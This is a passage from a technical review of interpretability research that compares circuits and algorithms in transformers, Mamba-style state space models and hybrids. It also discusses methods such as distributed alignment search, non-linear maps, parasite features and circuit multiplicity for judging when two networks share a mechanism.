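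Two models can contain the same features but compute or use them differently, so comparing their circuits requires interventions. Wang, Ge and colleagues intervened on Mamba to study induction, in which a model that has seen token A followed by token B predicts B when A appears again. They treated A as the key and B as its value, replaced activity along chosen paths through the model, and measured how much worse it predicted B.

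The 17th of the model's 24 layers mattered most. Its convolution combined A and B at the token after B, and the layer then stored the pair in its state. A transformer links A and B one position earlier, at B itself. Arora and colleagues found the same one-token delay in small Mamba networks trained on a synthetic recall task, so in this case the synthetic result also holds for a model trained on text. Wang, Ge and colleagues call the Mamba and transformer circuits the same algorithm, although they did not measure how closely the steps correspond and do not know why Mamba stores the pair one token late.

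In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) looked for a shared retrieval mechanism in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their main test was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions that the model answers with a letter. The model must both know the answer and find the letter that belongs to it.

They describe a two-stage mechanism they call *gather-and-aggregate*. A gather head collects the content of each option at that option's last token. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt reads these last tokens and passes on the information from the correct option.

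Researchers removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, stopping just before its MMLU score collapsed. In the last two remaining layers, they kept only one gather head and one aggregate head. This reduced model still answered 66.3% of the MMLU questions correctly. Without either head, it scored between 24% and 26%, the level expected from guessing. Its score on tests of general knowledge stayed at 39% throughout, so the two heads were needed for retrieval, not for factual knowledge.

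State space models have no attention heads, but researchers can write a layer's output as a weighted sum over earlier tokens and study the weights as they would attention weights. Bick and colleagues found gather-and-aggregate patterns in two of these models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. To test whether the patterns were sufficient, they restricted the selected gather heads to reading within an option and the selected aggregate heads to reading the last tokens of the options. They report that this did not reduce accuracy.

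The state space models carried out the two stages less precisely, with weights that spread onto neighbouring tokens. They also needed more heads. The reduced Llama kept 98% of its full MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%. Disabling 20 retrieval heads in the full models lowered Llama's score from 68.1% to 38.1% but Llamba's only from 60.7% to 59.0%, which suggests that retrieval in Llamba is distributed across many weak heads.

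Llamba is poor evidence that different architectures learn the same mechanism independently. Its retrieval heads are in the same two layers as those of Llama-3.1-8B, but its developers trained it to imitate that model. Falcon-Mamba did not learn from Llama in this way, so it provides most of the evidence for independent convergence.

Arora and colleagues found that small state space models retrieve answers directly. Bick and colleagues contrast this with their own result and suggest that synthetic tasks can lead to mechanisms that language models do not use. However, Arora and colleagues also found two stages inside Mamba's layers, which resolves much of the conflict.

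### What attention does in a hybrid model

Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent ones, so either kind of layer can learn a given function. In Zamba2-7B, which has mostly Mamba-2 layers, Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads from aggregating information at the last token. The model's MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its score on general-knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%.

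Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off all attention in three other hybrids, two versions of RecurrentGemma and one of Jamba. Retrieval fell to 0%, and the recurrent layers did not compensate. Retrieval was nearly perfect when they kept just 15% of the attention heads.

Recurrent layers can retrieve without attention, as they do in Falcon-Mamba. In a hybrid, they may never learn retrieval because attention learns it more easily. A layer's role therefore depends on what else is in the network.

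Swapping parts between models gives a more direct measure of what a layer can do. Bick and colleagues trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate Llama's layers one at a time, then assembled them into a complete model. It scored 64% on general knowledge, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. They then restored the original layers one at a time. Most made no improvement, but restoring layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%, and restoring just one aggregate head from that layer raised it to 44%. In a similar experiment, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) kept ten of a transformer's retrieval heads and replaced the others with recurrent ones. The resulting model looked up values in a list with 99% accuracy, compared with 13.2% when no attention heads remained.

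### Learning a task from examples

State space models can also differ from one another. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on tasks defined only by examples in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. All seven could learn from the examples to some degree.

To look for the mechanism, the researchers used *function vectors*. They averaged a head's output over many prompts with examples of one task, and added this average to the same head's output on a prompt without examples. If the head carries information about the task, the model should then perform the task better. Adding the average improved performance in the transformers and in Mamba, but had little effect in Mamba-2. In the two hybrids, most of the improvement came from the attention heads.

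The contrast between Mamba and Mamba-2 is hard to interpret because the method treats a whole Mamba layer as one head, while Mamba-2 divides each layer into many. Each Mamba-2 head may be too small to perform a task alone. Disabling the selected heads harmed Mamba-2 about as much as it harmed the other models, so those heads do something useful. Wang, Tse and Zhu also had no control over the training data. Two of their transformers, from the Qwen and Llama families, differed somewhat despite having similar attention layers.

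### The shortage of matched models

Few pairs of large models differ only in architecture. Llama, Falcon-Mamba and Zamba2 come from different developers, who used different training data and procedures. NVIDIA has released a transformer and a hybrid for comparison, but these also differ in normalisation, position encoding, attention settings and activation functions (Li and Merrill, 2026, *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*).

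Li and Merrill therefore compared a more closely matched pair, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. Both have 7 billion weights, and their tokeniser, data mixture and training recipe are nearly the same. The hybrid replaces some attention layers with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. Across a range of texts, the researchers compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each actual next token.

The hybrid was better than the transformer overall, but its advantage depended on the kind of token. It gave about 3.9% more probability to content words such as nouns and verbs, and 2.4% more to function words such as "the" and "of". The advantage almost vanished when a token completed a long sequence that had already appeared in the text. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at tracking which person or object had which attribute, while the transformer was better at closing open brackets at every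 distance tested.

Of three smaller models trained on the same data mixture, each with a billion weights, one was purely recurrent, with no attention. Its average performance was close to the transformer's, but it was better at predicting content words that did not repeat earlier text and worse at completing repeated sequences of five tokens. In those sequences, it gave the right token roughly 10% to 18% less probability than the models with attention did.

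These differences fit the theory and the small experiments, in which attention helps with copying and recurrence helps with tracking a changing state. They are evidence that architecture still affects which tasks a model is good at after training on large amounts of text. They do not identify the circuits responsible, and Li and Merrill call repeated sequences only a weak indicator of copying. The comparison also used only one 7-billion-weight model of each design, so it does not measure how much two training runs of the same design would differ.

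Researchers have mostly applied the interventions that identify circuits to poorly matched models. Studies of the best-matched large pair, the Olmo models, have so far compared only their predictions. The weights of both models are public, so the tests of Bick and colleagues could be applied to them.

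## When two mechanisms count as the same

A researcher using interventions to determine whether the two Olmo models share a mechanism would have to decide how closely two computations must match to count as the same, and would need methods that can detect such a match.

### Three levels of sameness

Two networks share an *algorithm* if they compute the same variables and combine them in the same steps. They share a *representation* if they encode each variable in the same kind of activity pattern. They share *components* if corresponding neurons, attention heads or convolutions carry out each step. For example, two calculators that both keep a running total, one in binary and the other in decimal, would share an algorithm but not a representation.

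The recurrent networks and small transformers described earlier learned different algorithms for counting, because the recurrent networks carry a count and the transformers recompute it. Transformers that track shuffled objects can also use different algorithms, even when they have the same architecture. Mamba and the transformer use the same algorithm for recall, induction, but they link a key to its value with different components.

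Other findings concern representations. The MLPs and transformers with equal flip rates all had a rule signal that worked for every token, but they may have computed it differently. The disc and the torus that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found are different representations of the same two angles. Recurrent networks with different activation functions can have fixed points in different places but move between them in the same way. Transformers and state space models trained on the same web pages both represent a number's last digit in a form that a linear probe can read.

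Some findings therefore seem to contradict each other only because they answer different questions. For example, all networks could add numbers by the same general algorithm even though their internal representations form a disc in some networks and a torus in others.

Even after the level is named, whether two networks share an algorithm can depend on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. Any two networks that solve the counting task share the algorithm "work out how many responses are left", even though hardly any two share every arithmetic step. A claim that two networks share an algorithm therefore needs to specify the program and its variables.

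### Rotations and other linear maps

DAS tests whether a network follows a specified program, but the result depends on which maps the researcher allows between the network's activity and the program's variables. With a rotation, the GRUs trained on the same-object counting task fitted neither the up-down program, which keeps one count, nor the two-count program. Grant and colleagues then repeated the search, replacing the rotation $Q$ with any invertible matrix $X$, which can also stretch and skew the space. The same GRUs now fitted both programs with accuracy above 95%. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy with linear maps, first when each variable could occupy 16 or 64 dimensions and then when it could occupy only one.

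| Network and task | Single count | Number of D's | Number of R's | Single count, one dimension | Number of D's, one dimension | Number of R's, one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, multi-object | 0.991 | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.944 | 0.758 | 0.834 |
| GRU, same-object | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.680 | 0.507 | 0.890 |
| LSTM, multi-object | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
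| LSTM, same-object | 0.992 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.864 | 0.775 | 0.900 |

The GRUs trained on the multi-object task reached only about 92% on the two-count program, but with a rotation they had stayed below 50%.

A small example shows how one network can fit both programs. Suppose a network stores the number of D's in one neuron and the number of R's in another. After five D's and two R's, its state is (5, 2), and three responses are left. This is exactly the two-count program. But the matrix

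$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns (5, 2) into (3, 2), so the first coordinate is now the difference. Take a source sequence with four D's and three R's, which has one response left. $X$ turns its state into (1, 3). Swapping the first coordinate into the base gives (1, 2), and $X^{-1}$ turns this back into (3, 2). The network now has one response left, as the up-down program predicts for a count of 1. Swapping the first neuron directly gives (4, 2) instead, with two responses left, as the two-count program predicts. The network passes both tests.

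In this simple network, a 45-degree rotation could also isolate the difference. But a rotation has to read and change a variable along the same direction. Suppose a different network stores the count plus the phase in its first neuron and the phase alone in its second, with a phase of 1 after the trigger. A count of 3 then gives the state (4, 1), and changing the count to 1 should give (2, 1). The matrix $X$ does this because it reads the difference between the neurons but changes only the first. A rotation that reads the difference has to change both neurons, which gives (3, 2). The count is correct, but the phase is now 2, a value that never occurs in the network.

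Allowing more maps makes the test easier to pass. One of them is more likely to fit any given program, so a good fit rules out fewer programs. Grant and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the same-object GRUs, like the multi-object GRUs, have distinct variables for the count and the phase.

Given the linear results, the GRUs probably keep some record of both numbers. A state that held only the difference should fail the two-count test, because a difference of three could mean five D's and two R's or four D's and one R.

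Linear maps fitted less well to the program that always covers a distance of 20 after the trigger, which Grant and colleagues take as evidence that such maps cannot fit everything. The program reached 72.2% in a multi-object GRU and 89.4% in a same-object GRU. The 89.4% is weak evidence of a poor fit, because the researchers accepted a lower figure, 80.0%, as partial support for the summing program in transformers. Limiting each variable to one dimension made the programs distinguishable again in the multi-object GRUs, but not in the LSTMs.

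### Maps without a limit

If a researcher allows every invertible map, including non-linear ones, a perfect fit says nothing about the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such maps can align any network with any algorithm under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different states.
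3. Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that a state identifies the input that produced it. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation itself, like a lookup table. It can assign each state the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input, and after a swap it can put the network into a state that leads to the required output.

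In experiments, such maps fitted even networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. A non-linear map fitted this algorithm to models with random weights with 100% accuracy.

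Non-linear maps can also remove an apparent difference between layers. In an MLP trained on the equality task of Geiger and colleagues, rotations fitted the two equality variables well in the first layer but much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network represents them. Non-linear maps fitted almost perfectly in every layer.

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names used to fit the map. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with a randomly initialised model of 410 million weights. The trained model still reached 100% accuracy with a non-linear map and fairly high accuracy with a linear one. Testing on unfamiliar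 inputs can therefore reveal when a map has memorised its examples. The experiment involved only one algorithm, so it does not show that such tests can also distinguish between two algorithms in a trained network.

Researchers can also restrict the map, for example to linear functions. During training, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would expect if these maps detect something the model has learned. But a linear map can miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to believe the variable is stored linearly, and know of no general rule for other cases.

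### False variables in linear maps

Linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can do this by joining two directions in the network's activity. One direction distinguishes the inputs but does not affect the output being studied, and the other affects that output but does not distinguish the inputs. Joining them makes them look like a single variable.

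Suppose a language model correctly chooses between "is" and "are". One of its neurons records the subject's gender, with a value of −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", but has no outgoing connections. A separate direction controls the verb, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The state is then (−2, −1) for "man" and (2, −1) for "woman". If "man" is the base and "woman" is the source, replacing the base's activity along the line halfway between the two directions with the source's changes the state to (0, 1), and the model writes "are". The subject's gender appears to determine the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

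A rotation is enough in this example because the gender signal is strong. If the neuron's values were −0.5 and 0.5, the swap would change the verb's value only from −1 to −0.5, which is still singular. A general linear map could amplify the change. The researchers proved that linear maps can find false variables whenever the two directions separate the inputs and outputs clearly enough, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions.

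They also found such variables in trained models, using a rotation followed by a linear map in only two dimensions. In Pythia-1B, they made the subject's gender control the verb. In Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for the carried 1 in sums such as 27 + 64. Replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The swaps worked well, but removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model hardly depended on them, although other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a removal.

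Another check was to move the state to many points in the two-dimensional space and record the output at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the false variables, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues had earlier made a similar objection about directions that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* recounts a reply by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who argued that a real variable can also lie partly along such a direction, so an intervention is not wrong merely because it uses one. The removal test avoids this dispute because it checks whether the model needs the variable, whatever its direction.

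### Many explanations of one network

Even an exhaustive search of a tiny network can leave many explanations of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

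The researchers tested every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, there were 536 ways to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity. The researchers also searched for neurons that could hold the variables of two algorithms. They found 159 placements of these variables with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

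Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more than four gates did not clearly reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

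These totals overstate the disagreement about algorithms. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm placed in different neurons as different explanations, so many of the conflicts are only about which neurons carry out the algorithm. But two different algorithms also passed the test perfectly in the same network. So if researchers find one algorithm in a transformer and another in a recurrent network, the difference may come from which algorithm they tested in each.

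One response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. That may be enough for many purposes, but not for claiming that two mechanisms differ, which requires ruling out a shared explanation. They also discuss stricter responses, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or requiring several independent kinds of evidence. Choosing the simplest circuit did not help much in these experiments because it did not single out one explanation.

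### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing a program. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect how it does the task, so the variants should keep its algorithm. They then check whether a network's activity is more similar to that of its own variant or to that of the other network. If the network's own variant is closer in a share $p$ of the comparisons, the score is

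$$1 - |2p - 1|.$$

If the two networks share an algorithm, neither should be consistently closer, so $p$ should be about one half and the score about 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and two count. They made 100 transformers for each program. Networks with the same program scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs, but 0.01 between the sorting programs and the counting programs.

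They then compared two families of language models, Pythia and GPT-2, on the task of naming the person who receives something. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The score averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Both families are transformers, so this difference, too, arose without a change from attention to recurrence.

The method uses representations to compare algorithms, and Sun and Toneva tested it only on transformers. A recurrent network could run the same algorithm as a transformer even if no linear map relates their activity. A low score between the two architectures could therefore mean that their algorithms differ, or only that their representations do.

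### What would justify a claim of difference

To support a claim that a recurrent network and a transformer learned different algorithms for the same task, a researcher should specify at least two programs and choose interventions for which the programs predict different outputs. Swaps that change neither program's output should not count towards the accuracy.

The researcher should then test every program on both networks, using the same kind of map and the same number of dimensions. Each network should fit one program and not the other. A failed search alone is weak evidence. For example, the same-object GRUs failed with a rotation but succeeded with a linear map. Interventions that need no map are more reliable. Grant and colleagues replaced a transformer's whole state between its layers, so the result could not depend on a choice of map.

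Several controls can expose a false fit. The search should fail on untrained networks of both architectures and when it is given a program known to be wrong. Removing the supposed variable should harm performance, and the states after a swap should resemble states the network enters without one.

The map also has to work on tokens, names or lengths that weren't used to fit it. If the two algorithms would make different errors outside the training range, the networks should make those errors too, as the ReLU and tanh networks did when irrelevant signals became very strong. If the algorithms agree on every input, the evidence has to come from the interventions. In either case, the difference should be larger than the variation between seeds and should remain when each architecture has well-chosen training settings.

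The counting study meets part of this standard. It compared several programs and replaced whole states in the transformers. However, it checked linear maps against a poorly fitting program in only two GRUs, and it tested no quantity above 20. Its evidence that small transformers do not pass a running count from one response to the next is stronger than its evidence for the exact program each recurrent network follows.
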